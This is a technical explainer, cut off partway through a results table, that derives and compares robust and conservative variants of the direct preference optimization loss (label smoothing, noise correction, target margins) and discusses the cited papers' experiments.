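# Robust and conservative preference losses: label smoothing, noise correction, target margins and distributional robustness in direct preference optimization

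## How DPO turns one comparison into an unlimited push

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring ones. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function of the kind used to train a classifier. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the paper came out in May 2023, and that people took until about the autumn to find data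 and settings that made DPO work.

The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between the two answers however wide the gap already is, and it does so for every pair, including mislabeled ones. In response, researchers have proposed many altered losses, most of them called "robust" or "conservative". These names cover several different changes, some of which have opposite effects. The differences are easiest to see from what plain DPO does with a single comparison.

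### From a comparison to a loss

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It trains one copy of the model and keeps a second copy, the reference model, frozen for comparison. Below, π(y) is the trained model's probability of a response y and ref(y) is the reference model's, both for the same prompt.

To turn marks into numbers, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that only the difference in reward decides how often people prefer response A to response B:

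P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A difference of 0 gives an even split, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and no finite difference gives 100%.

RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward while staying near the reference model:

maximize (average of r(y) over the model's own responses) − β · KL(π ‖ ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

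π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues saw that they did not need it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z,

and since Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, it drops out of the difference on which the Bradley-Terry model depends. What remains of the reward, β log(π(y)/ref(y)), is the implicit reward: a score that anyone can read off from two sets of probabilities, without training a reward model. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin, m. The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model then assigns to the recorded label:

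L(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training has made the chosen response 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. In natural logarithms these are changes of +2 and −3, so the log-ratio gap h is 5 nats. Multiplying h by β gives a margin of 0.5, which implies a 62% probability that a rater prefers the chosen response. At the start of training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693.

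The loss depends only on the margin, so the chosen response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Lambert shows this in a training run of the one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down.

### A weight that shrinks and never reaches zero

How hard a pair pushes the model depends on the slope of the loss at its present margin. The derivative of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The gradient for one pair is thus

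−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight. The table gives its value at several margins and the log-ratio gap each margin corresponds to when β is 0.1.

| Margin m | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Log-ratio gap h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
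| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | −50 nats |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 20 nats |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 50 nats |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 100 nats |

The weight concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, raising the preferred response's probability and lowering the rejected one's at full strength, the language model could degenerate.

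On the right-hand side of the curve, the weight falls fast but stays positive, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. If one pair could move its margin freely under plain gradient descent, the margin would grow slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaching 10 would take about 150 times as long as reaching 5. The push is "unlimited" in that the loss sets no upper limit on the margin, but a short training run may stop well before the margin gets large.

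DPO gives the most weight to pairs with large negative margins, and some of those pairs are mislabelled. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of other pairs may strongly favour the better answer in a pair whose label names the worse one. If the margin measured against that label is −5, the gradient weight is 0.993, close to its maximum. A correctly labelled pair on which the model is equally confident has a margin of +5 and a weight of 0.0067, so the mislabelled pair gets 148 times the weight. The loss cannot distinguish the annotators' mistakes from the model's, since both produce a large negative margin, so it concentrates training on both.

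### When the recorded preference is unanimous

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β, the one setting meant to keep the model near its starting point, can stop working altogether when the loss is fully minimized.

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and a share p of raters prefer A. Averaged over many raters, the DPO loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), where m is the margin of A over B. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, which gives a margin of log(p/(1 − p)). If 80% of raters prefer A, the best margin is 1.39. This margin depends only on the raters' preferences, but the trained model's probabilities also depend on β, because the log-ratio gap is the margin divided by β. The model gives A a probability of 0.53 when β is 10 and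 0.80 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the probability of B is about one in a million. In this case β works as intended, since a large value keeps the model close to the reference model's even split.

If every rater prefers A, the best margin becomes log(1/0), which is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β. The optimum therefore assigns B a probability of zero, whether β is 0.1 or 1,000. β cannot prevent this because it enters the DPO loss only as a multiplier inside the margin, and the loss has no separate penalty for distance from the reference model.

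Few real preferences are unanimous, but they can look unanimous in the data. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B. If the dataset holds three opinions, all three favour A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If it holds only one, the recorded preference is always unanimous, and one time in five it is the minority view. In that case, the DPO optimum gives zero probability to the response that most people prefer.

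Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures reward. On that scale, moving a preference from 50% to 60% counts as much as moving it from 99% to 99.33%, so the loss keeps rewarding greater certainty long after it makes any practical difference. They also explain why RLHF suffers less, although in theory it has the same optimum. With unanimous labels, the ideal reward model would assign infinite rewards, but practitioners regularize the reward model and it underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can counterbalance them. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, where they describe DPO as prone to under-regularized models that settle on one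 response.

Azar and colleagues tested the argument in tiny experiments with three possible responses. They recorded each of the three pairwise comparisons once, in a consistent order, and trained for 18,000 steps, repeating every run with ten random seeds. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every value of β they tried. In the opposite case, a response that never won a comparison ended with a probability of zero. They think this second pattern is more common in real data, because a language model can produce so many responses that most appear in a dataset at most once, and many never have the chance to win. Gradients shrink as training proceeds, but this did not prevent the extreme probabilities in these runs, probably because the Adam optimizer rescales small gradients and so offsets much of the slowdown.

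It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) accept the analysis but add that preferences in practice are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss then behaves reasonably well. That is true of a population's preferences, but a pair with only one label is deterministic in the data whatever the population thinks. A better defence of DPO is that a language model cannot set the margin for each pair independently. Its parameters are shared across all prompts, so similar pairs with conflicting labels act somewhat like repeated opinions on the same pair and limit each other's effect on the margin. This defence weakens with larger models or longer training, since a model with enough capacity can satisfy every label separately. Early stopping also helps, as Azar and colleagues concede, though they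 proposed a squared loss with a finite target for every pair.

### One form for many losses

Nothing in the definition of the margin forces anyone to use the logistic curve. Tang and colleagues observed that deciding which of two responses is better is ordinary binary classification, a field with decades of loss functions on the shelf, and that any of them can take the place of −log σ. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the same general form:

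loss = average over preference pairs of g(m).

DPO uses g(m) = −log σ(m), a hinge loss uses g(m) = max(0, 1 − m), and a squared loss uses g(m) = (m − 1)². For each loss, the gradient weight is −g′(m), the downward slope of g, so a plot of g shows how hard a pair pushes at each margin. Tang and colleagues require only that g slope downwards at m = 0, so that the first training step moves towards the chosen response.

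Most robust losses differ from DPO only in the shape of g, which a designer can change at either end. The right tail, where the model already ranks the pair as labelled, determines whether the pair ever stops pushing the model. The left tail, where the model ranks the pair the other way, determines how hard a suspect label can push. DPO's weight never reaches zero on the right, and on the left it rises towards 1. But the weight of the squared loss, 2(1 − m), keeps growing there as the model's ranking contradicts the label more strongly.

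### Three problems under one name

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard definition of wrong labels, flip noise, in which each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability ε. This flip rate lies between 0 and one half, and at one half the labels would carry no information. A flip happens when someone prefers A but the dataset says B. If 80% of people prefer A, the 20% who prefer B are reporting genuine preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for, so their labels are not flips. The definition also applies the same flip rate to every pair, which is convenient for proofs but probably wrong for human annotators, who make more mistakes when the two answers are close.

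Flip noise and the memorization of individual pairs cause opposite errors in the margin, though they are often treated as the same problem. In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer response A. With unlimited labels and a flip rate of 10%, the recorded share for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the margin that minimizes the DPO loss falls from 1.39 to 1.05, which leaves the model less sure of A than it should be. Memorization makes the model too sure. With one label per pair and no flips, the optimal margin is infinite, when 1.39 would have been right. A loss that holds margins down is therefore a sensible treatment for memorization, but on a pair with many noisy labels it would worsen the error that the flips cause. Both errors are present in an actual dataset, where most pairs have a single label and an unknown fraction of the labels are flipped.

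A third issue is overoptimization, a term from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues studied RLHF using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the gold model's labels and optimized against it. Too much of this optimization harms true quality even as the imperfect score improves, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to it by comparing true quality with the KL budget, which is how far training lets the model move from the reference model. They found the same decline at large budgets, often before the model had finished one pass through its dataset, so repeated passes over the same pairs cannot fully explain it.

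The suspected cause is that the loss only indirectly constrains the probability of out-of-distribution responses, meaning those that appear in no pair. A preference dataset covers a minute part of what a language model can write. Researchers still treat this as an open problem with its own remedies. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate portions of the data and combine them by a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of one good model, whereas the guarantees for plain DPO require it to cover those of every model that training might produce. Correcting every flipped label would not improve that coverage.

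## Label smoothing: conservative DPO

Plain DPO sets no limit on the margin of a pair whose recorded labels all agree. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed a small change in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences & relationship to IPO*. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty, and training minimizes

(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m).

Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfident classifiers, to preference pairs. Its loss includes L(−m), the DPO loss for the same pair with its label reversed. Setting ε to 0.1 amounts to making ten copies of every pair and reversing the label on one of them. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for RLHF with the same loss and, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, got better results than ordinary RLHF on noisy data.

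Trying cDPO means changing one setting, "label_smoothing", which is 0 by default in both PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the TRL training library. In TRL 0.9.4, the same setting also sets the flip rate ε for rDPO, the noise-corrected loss, where a larger ε pushes pairs further apart. Switching between the two losses without changing ε therefore reverses its effect.

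### A linear charge on the margin

The cDPO formula has a simpler form. L(−m) is log(1 + exp(m)), and taking exp(m) out of the bracket gives

L(−m) = m + log(1 + exp(−m)) = L(m) + m.

The whole loss is then

L(m) + εm,

which is ordinary DPO plus a charge of ε for every unit of margin. The DPO part flattens out as the margin grows, but the charge keeps rising at a constant rate, so beyond some point a wider gap costs more than it gains. The gradient weight is

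σ(−m) − ε,

and it reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), the target margin. Beyond the target the weight is negative, and training pulls the pair back together by lowering the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The table shows how far apart the two responses can move before that happens. The odds factor is the change, relative to the reference model, in how many times more probable the chosen response is than the rejected one.

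| ε | Target margin | Gap h at β = 0.1 | Odds factor at β = 0.1 | Odds factor at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 nats | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 9,801 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 nats | 3.5 billion | 81 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 14 nats | 1 million | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4 nats | 58 | 2.3 |

A factor of 3.5 billion amounts to a small change per token, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If both responses are 200 tokens long and share the change equally, each token of the chosen response becomes about 6% more probable on average and each token of the rejected one about 5% less. The limit is still loose, and a short training run may never reach it. Below the limit, cDPO differs from DPO only in that every gradient weight is smaller by ε. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5, the range that Hugging Face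 gives as typical, tightens the limit much more than doubling ε does.

A finite target also restores β's control over how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the earlier example with unanimous raters, DPO gave response B zero probability at every β. With ε = 0.1, cDPO gives it a probability of 0.45 when β is 10 and 0.10 when β is 1.

cDPO protects against wrong labels less than its description suggests. A mislabelled pair at a margin of −5 has a gradient weight of 0.993 under DPO and 0.893 under cDPO. Once training has brought the correctly labelled pairs to the target of 2.20, their gradient is zero, while a mislabelled pair at −2.20 still has a weight of 0.8. The correct pairs counteract it only after their margins fall below the target. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which uses cDPO to teach models to tell valid from invalid reasoning paths, says the loss upweights correct preferences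 and downweights incorrect ones. The formula cannot do this, since it subtracts the same ε from every weight whether the label is right or wrong. cDPO does limit memorization, but when a pair has many noisy labels, it further shrinks a margin that the flipped labels have already made too small. rDPO corrects this bias.

### A bound on the likelihood

Chowdhury and colleagues also derive the cDPO loss from the flip-noise model. The dataset names A as the better response either because A won and no flip occurred, or because B won and a flip did. The model's probability for the recorded label is therefore

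(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m),

and the exact loss under flip noise is the negative log of this sum. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. Taking the logs first and averaging afterwards thus gives a loss that is never below the exact one, and this is the cDPO loss. Minimizing it pushes down a ceiling on the exact loss.

The strength of this justification depends on how close the ceiling lies. At a margin of 0, where training starts, the two losses have the same value and the same slope. In both tails they separate. With ε = 0.1, a pair at a margin of −5 has a gradient weight of 0.05 under the exact loss and 0.89 under cDPO, because the exact loss treats such a strong contradiction as a probable flip. At +5 the exact loss still pushes the pair apart, with a weight of 0.006, and cDPO pulls it together, with a weight of −0.093. The exact loss therefore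 discounts labels that contradict the model and has no target margin, whereas cDPO has a target margin and discounts almost nothing. Jensen's inequality explains where the formula comes from, but the resistance to flips gets lost on the way. (The same formula also arises as a worst case over labels.)

### Targets from graded feedback

A single ε for the whole dataset gives a narrow win the same target margin as an obvious one. Many datasets record how much better the chosen response was, and Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, put that information into the loss. Their method, MMPO, gives each pair its own target probability,

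p = σ(γ × quality gap),

where the quality gap is the difference between the two responses' scores and γ is a scale tuned for validation accuracy. The loss is p L(m) + (1 − p) L(−m), or cDPO with ε set to 1 − p for that pair. Its target margin works out as γ times the quality gap, so the margins that the model learns are proportional to the ratings. In an example that Kim and colleagues give, a pair with scores of 10 and 1 gets a target probability of 0.95, and a pair with scores of 10 and 7 gets 0.7. These correspond to ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.3.

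Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models with two and seven billion parameters on two datasets: UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10, and SHP, where the scores come from Reddit users' votes. They tested the models on MT-bench, a set of chat questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. After training on UltraFeedback, the larger model scored 7.53 with MMPO, 7.40 with DPO, and 7.12 with cDPO at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, so uniform smoothing made it worse. On SHP, DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. They give no cDPO score for SHP, the noisier of the two datasets.

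The UltraFeedback differences may be too small to interpret. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs without a positive score difference, the DPO score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. This drop is larger than the difference between DPO and cDPO, even though removing those pairs should have done almost no harm.

The margin measurements are more informative. During a third pass through UltraFeedback, the DPO model's margins on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while the MMPO model kept moderate margins and improved. MMPO also halved the calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted and actual preference rates, from 0.198 to 0.097 on pairs from other datasets. Both results fit the view that finite targets limit memorization.

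Kim and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used each to pick the best of n answers. A larger n means stronger optimization against the reward model. With an ordinary two-billion-parameter reward model, the MT-bench score rose to 5.19 at n = 64, then fell to 5.16 at n = 256. With an MMPO reward model, it rose from 5.11 to 5.28 between the same two values of n. They take this as a sign that the MMPO model resists overoptimization, but such a small drop on a ten-point scale is weak evidence that the ordinary model was overoptimized.

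*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also raises an objection in principle to soft targets, which is that cDPO can fit the distribution of preferences accurately and still concentrate the model's probability on low-reward responses. This can happen because DPO measures margins relative to the reference model. A pair with a target probability of 0.6 has a target margin of 0.41, which at β = 0.1 lets the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grow by a factor of 58. If the reference model made the rejected response a thousand times more probable, that response remains more probable after training, even though most people like it less. The paper proposes averaging geometrically instead of linearly, which can move probability to high-reward responses, as DPO does.

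### Smoothing from the model's own record

Most datasets carry no grades, and Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask how large ε should be in that case. Their argument does not depend on flips. A single label is one draw from a range of opinions, so the gradient computed from it varies with who happened to be asked. Without smoothing, this gradient is right on average but noisy. At ε = ½ the noise disappears, because both possible labels produce the same gradient, but then the label no longer teaches the model anything. The compromise with the smallest squared error is

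ε = 2q(1 − q),

where q is the share of people who prefer one of the responses. It gives 0.32 for a pair on which 80% agree and 0 for a unanimous one.

Nobody can observe q for a pair with one label, so Huang and colleagues estimate disagreement across groups of pairs. Their algorithm groups pairs by how confidently the model predicts the preference, then sets each group's ε to the fraction of recorded labels that contradict the predictions. If 30% of the labels in a group contradict the predictions, every pair in that group gets ε = 0.3. This adds negligible computation because training already produces the predictions.

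The resulting model is deliberately underconfident. Where 80% of people prefer A, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 68%. Huang and colleagues tested the method on chat models with 7 and 15 billion parameters, using GPT-4 and a reward model as judges. Both judges preferred its responses to those of DPO more often than the reverse. On the smaller model, this held when the DPO baseline used any of three constant smoothing levels. One weakness of the method is that it estimates disagreement from the training data. On the first pass, the model makes each prediction before it has trained on that pair, so the disagreement count is a fair test. On later passes, the model may have memorized the label and so agree with it, which lowers the estimate of ε and weakens the smoothing as the model memorizes more labels.

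### Offsets that follow the margin

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the loss to the model's current predictions. Its method, γ-PO, replaces L(m) with L(m − γᵢ), where γᵢ is an offset for pair i. The paper calls this offset a target margin, but the loss still favors a larger margin after m reaches γᵢ, because the gradient weight, σ(γᵢ − m), is positive at every margin. A larger offset increases that weight. For each batch, the algorithm chooses the offsets that minimize the loss plus a penalty for spreading them unevenly. Pairs with wide margins get larger offsets and ambiguous pairs get smaller ones, which shifts some of the gradient weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

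Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing with a different ε for each pair, larger where the margin is narrow. They set the two losses equal and solve for ε. When the baseline offset is 0, their formula reduces to

ε ≈ δ σ(−m)/m,

where δ is the pair's offset minus the baseline. But losses with equal values can have very different slopes, and training follows the slope. At a margin of 2, DPO has a weight of 0.119. Adding an offset of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.074, the same amount as smoothing with ε = 0.037. The offset increases the weight to 0.182 and the smoothing reduces it to 0.082.

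The formula can also give ε the wrong sign. γ-PO gives ambiguous pairs a below-average offset, which makes δ negative. If the margin is small but positive, ε is then negative, which is the opposite of smoothing. The approximation also requires δ to be much smaller than the margin, which excludes the pairs with margins near zero that the method is meant to help. Describing γ-PO as a mild reweighting in favour of clear pairs is more accurate.

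Sun and colleagues mostly applied γ-PO to SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token and subtracts a fixed offset. On four models with seven to nine billion parameters, γ-PO, with its adaptive offsets, raised the average win rate on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, by 2.1 to 5.8 percentage points. It is less certain that adapting the offsets caused the gains. For the Mistral model, the plotted offsets range only from about 0.23 to 0.28, and a difference of 0.05 can change a gradient weight by at most 0.0125, which seems very little to explain a gain of 2.1 points.

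Sun and colleagues also flipped some of the Mistral model's training labels at random. The lead of adaptive offsets over plain SimPO was 2.1 points on the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%. If the offsets worked by countering wrong labels, that lead should have grown as the labels got worse. They also tested SimPO with what they call the rDPO correction, which finished 0.4 points behind γ-PO with 10% of labels flipped and 0.6 behind with 20%. The formula they print for rDPO is the cDPO loss, so this version may have used plain label smoothing.

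## Correcting for a known flip rate: provably robust DPO

Flipped labels make the model less sure of the better response than it should be, and label smoothing lowers its confidence further. Chowdhury and colleagues designed provably robust DPO (rDPO) to restore the lost confidence. Their loss takes the cDPO formula, changes the plus sign to a minus and divides by a constant:

R(m) = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

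The method treats the flip rate ε as known.

### A loss that is right on average

The method comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a paper on ordinary two-class classification whose first author also co-wrote the rDPO paper. They looked for a replacement loss that, averaged over random flips, equals the original loss on the true label. For a preference pair, let m be the margin of response A over response B. A label naming A costs R(m) and a label naming B costs R(−m), so the replacement must satisfy

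(1 − ε) R(m) + ε R(−m) = L(m) when A is the true winner, and

(1 − ε) R(−m) + ε R(m) = L(−m) when B is.

These are two linear equations in two unknowns, R(m) and R(−m), and solving them gives the rDPO formula. Substituting it back into the case where A won confirms the result:

(1 − ε) R(m) + ε R(−m) = [(1 − ε)² L(m) − ε(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε(1 − ε) L(−m) − ε² L(m)] / (1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m).

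The terms in L(−m) cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The proof does not depend on the shape of L, so the same correction works for other losses.

Natarajan and colleagues allowed a different flip rate for each class, which is useful when, for example, annotators miss a disease more often than they wrongly report one. The two responses in a preference pair don't belong to fixed classes, so a single rate is a natural simplification. In one of their tests, on linearly separable synthetic data, a classifier trained with the corrected logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy although 40% of the training labels were wrong.

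### A bonus where cDPO has a charge

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the rDPO loss simplifies to

R(m) = L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO charges ε for every unit of margin, while rDPO pays a bonus of ε/(1 − 2ε). The gradient weight is therefore

σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε),

which is larger than DPO's at every margin and never falls below the bonus.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
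| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 2.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 2.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 | 2.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.100 | 0.125 | 2.000 |

rDPO pushes harder for a large margin when labels are noisier because random flips already act as label smoothing. When a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average DPO loss is (1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m), which is exactly the cDPO loss on clean labels. Running cDPO on noisy labels therefore smooths them a second time. The flips add an average penalty of ε per unit of margin. The rDPO bonus favours the true winner on correct labels and the true loser on flipped ones, so its average effect is (1 − 2ε) × ε/(1 − 2ε) = ε per unit of margin, which cancels the penalty.

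The cancellation holds only on average. On a flipped pair, rDPO pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. Their formula for the variance of the loss shows how much has to average out. For a single pair it simplifies to

ε(1 − ε) m² / (1 − 2ε)².

At a margin of 5, the clean DPO loss is 0.0067, but the standard deviation of the rDPO loss around that value is 1.9 when ε is 0.1 and 12 when ε is 0.4.

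rDPO does reduce the influence of flipped labels in one respect. A mislabelled pair at −5 gets 8.5 times the weight of a correct pair at +5 when ε is 0.1, and 1.5 times when ε is 0.4, compared with 148 times under DPO. These ratios may matter more than the absolute weights, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels a change in the overall scale of the gradients. With near-equal weights, training comes close to a majority vote among similar pairs, in which a confident contradiction counts for little more than any other label. The danger is that a language model trained with equal weights can degenerate, as Rafailov and colleagues found.

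### What keeps the margins finite

When ε is above zero, the rDPO loss on a single pair has no minimum, because it goes below zero and keeps falling linearly at large margins, where the DPO loss flattens out. Under plain gradient descent with ε = 0.1, a freely moving margin takes 2.6 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5, compared with about 150 times as long under DPO. rDPO makes the memorization problem worse, because a pair with a single label reaches large margins much sooner.

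In a large population of labels, the flipped ones prevent this by pushing the margin in the opposite direction. If a pair's labels are split in the expected proportions, its average loss is the clean DPO loss, which is never negative. A real dataset with one label per pair lacks this protection unless the model treats similar pairs alike. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the model's parameters stay within a fixed bound, which also bounds the margins. In practice nobody imposes such a bound, so early stopping has to limit the margins instead. Their sentiment experiment ran for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs on a training set of 10,000, or 1.6 passes through the data.

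Not every corrected loss is unbounded. Applying the correction to the squared loss (m − 1)² gives

m² − 2m/(1 − 2ε) + 1,

which has its minimum at m = 1/(1 − 2ε). The target margin moves from 1 to 1.25 when ε is 0.1, and to 5 when ε is 0.4, but it stays finite. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) fares worse. Beyond a margin of 1, where the ordinary hinge loss is flat, the corrected one falls without limit. It also stops being convex, as Natarajan and colleagues point out, so the usual guarantees about finding its minimum no longer apply. The corrected logistic and squared losses remain convex, because the correction adds only a straight line to the former and moves the minimum of the latter.

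### What each loss learns from unlimited data

Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A to response B and that 20% of labels are flipped. The dataset then names A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of comparisons. With unlimited labels for this pair and ε set correctly, the three losses lead to these results:

| Loss | Predicted preference for A | Margin | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
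| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 | 22 nats |
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 | 10 nats |
| cDPO | 64% | 0.59 | 6 nats |

Only rDPO recovers the true preference, but all three losses rank A above B. Uniform flips below one half never change which response has the majority, so with enough data they mainly shrink the margins. Natarajan and colleagues found the same in ordinary classification when both classes have the same flip rate. The best decision threshold stays at one half, and their second method, which reweights the classes, becomes the standard uncorrected classifier.

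A smaller β can offset much of the shrinkage. In this example, DPO with β = 0.048 reaches the same 22-nat gap as rDPO with β = 0.1. But no single β corrects every pair, because flips shrink the margins of strong preferences by a larger fraction than those of weak ones. DPO learns 59% of the correct margin for a pair on which 60% of people prefer A, but only 29% for a pair on which 99% do. Even so, when two losses are compared at the same β, part of any difference between them may come from how far each lets the model move from the reference model.

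rDPO's advantage is much less reliable when there are few labels. Its optimal margin is infinite whenever the recorded share for A reaches 80%, because a true preference of 100% and a flip rate of 20% would produce that share. If the dataset has ten labels for this pair, at least eight are for A about half the time. DPO's optimal margin is infinite only if all ten are for A, which happens 5% of the time.

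The exact loss under flip noise would also recover the margin of 2.20. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe rDPO as an unbiased correction of this loss. Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected the exact loss because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. The two do differ, but with unlimited data the exact loss still has its minimum at the correct margin. The stronger argument for rDPO is that its loss is convex when the model's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, as it might with the exact loss.

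### The guarantee

The theorem behind the name "provably robust" limits how much reward the trained model loses compared with the ideal one, π*. It makes these assumptions:

- True preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and every label flips with the same known probability ε, below one half.
- The policy is log-linear: the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from normalization. For a language model this roughly means training only the last layer. The weights also stay within a fixed bound.
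- The starting model, which generates the responses in the pairs, has good coverage: its responses vary along every direction in the feature space.

With n preference pairs and d trainable parameters, the shortfall in reward is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

This rate also requires the sampled pairs to cover all the features. Otherwise the bound has an extra term that shrinks more slowly, as n to the power of −¼. Setting ε to zero gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, which Chowdhury and colleagues believed was the first of its kind.

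Since the error bound falls as 1/√n, noise multiplies the number of pairs needed to guarantee a given accuracy by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual increase may be different. The theorem gives no bound for DPO trained on noisy labels, so it does not prove that rDPO does better on a dataset of a given size.

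The bound gives little numerical guidance for real training runs. Even the last layer of a language model usually has far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, which makes √(d/n) greater than one. The constant depends on how flat the logistic curve is at the largest margin the parameter bound allows. If margins can reach 10 instead of 5, the theorem requires about 21,000 times as many pairs. For neural networks trained in full, the corresponding bound on the parameter error includes a term that does not vanish as the dataset grows. The theorem does establish that, in a simple model with a known flip rate, noise slows learning without making the final answer wrong.

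### The original experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO in 2024 on models that were small even then. In the main experiment, gpt2-large had to write positive continuations of IMDb film reviews, given the first 20 tokens of each. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and scored four continuations of each opening. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the training labels. The table shows the mean reward of the trained models' reviews after different numbers of steps. SLiC uses a hinge loss, and IPO uses the squared loss that Azar and colleagues proposed.

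| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
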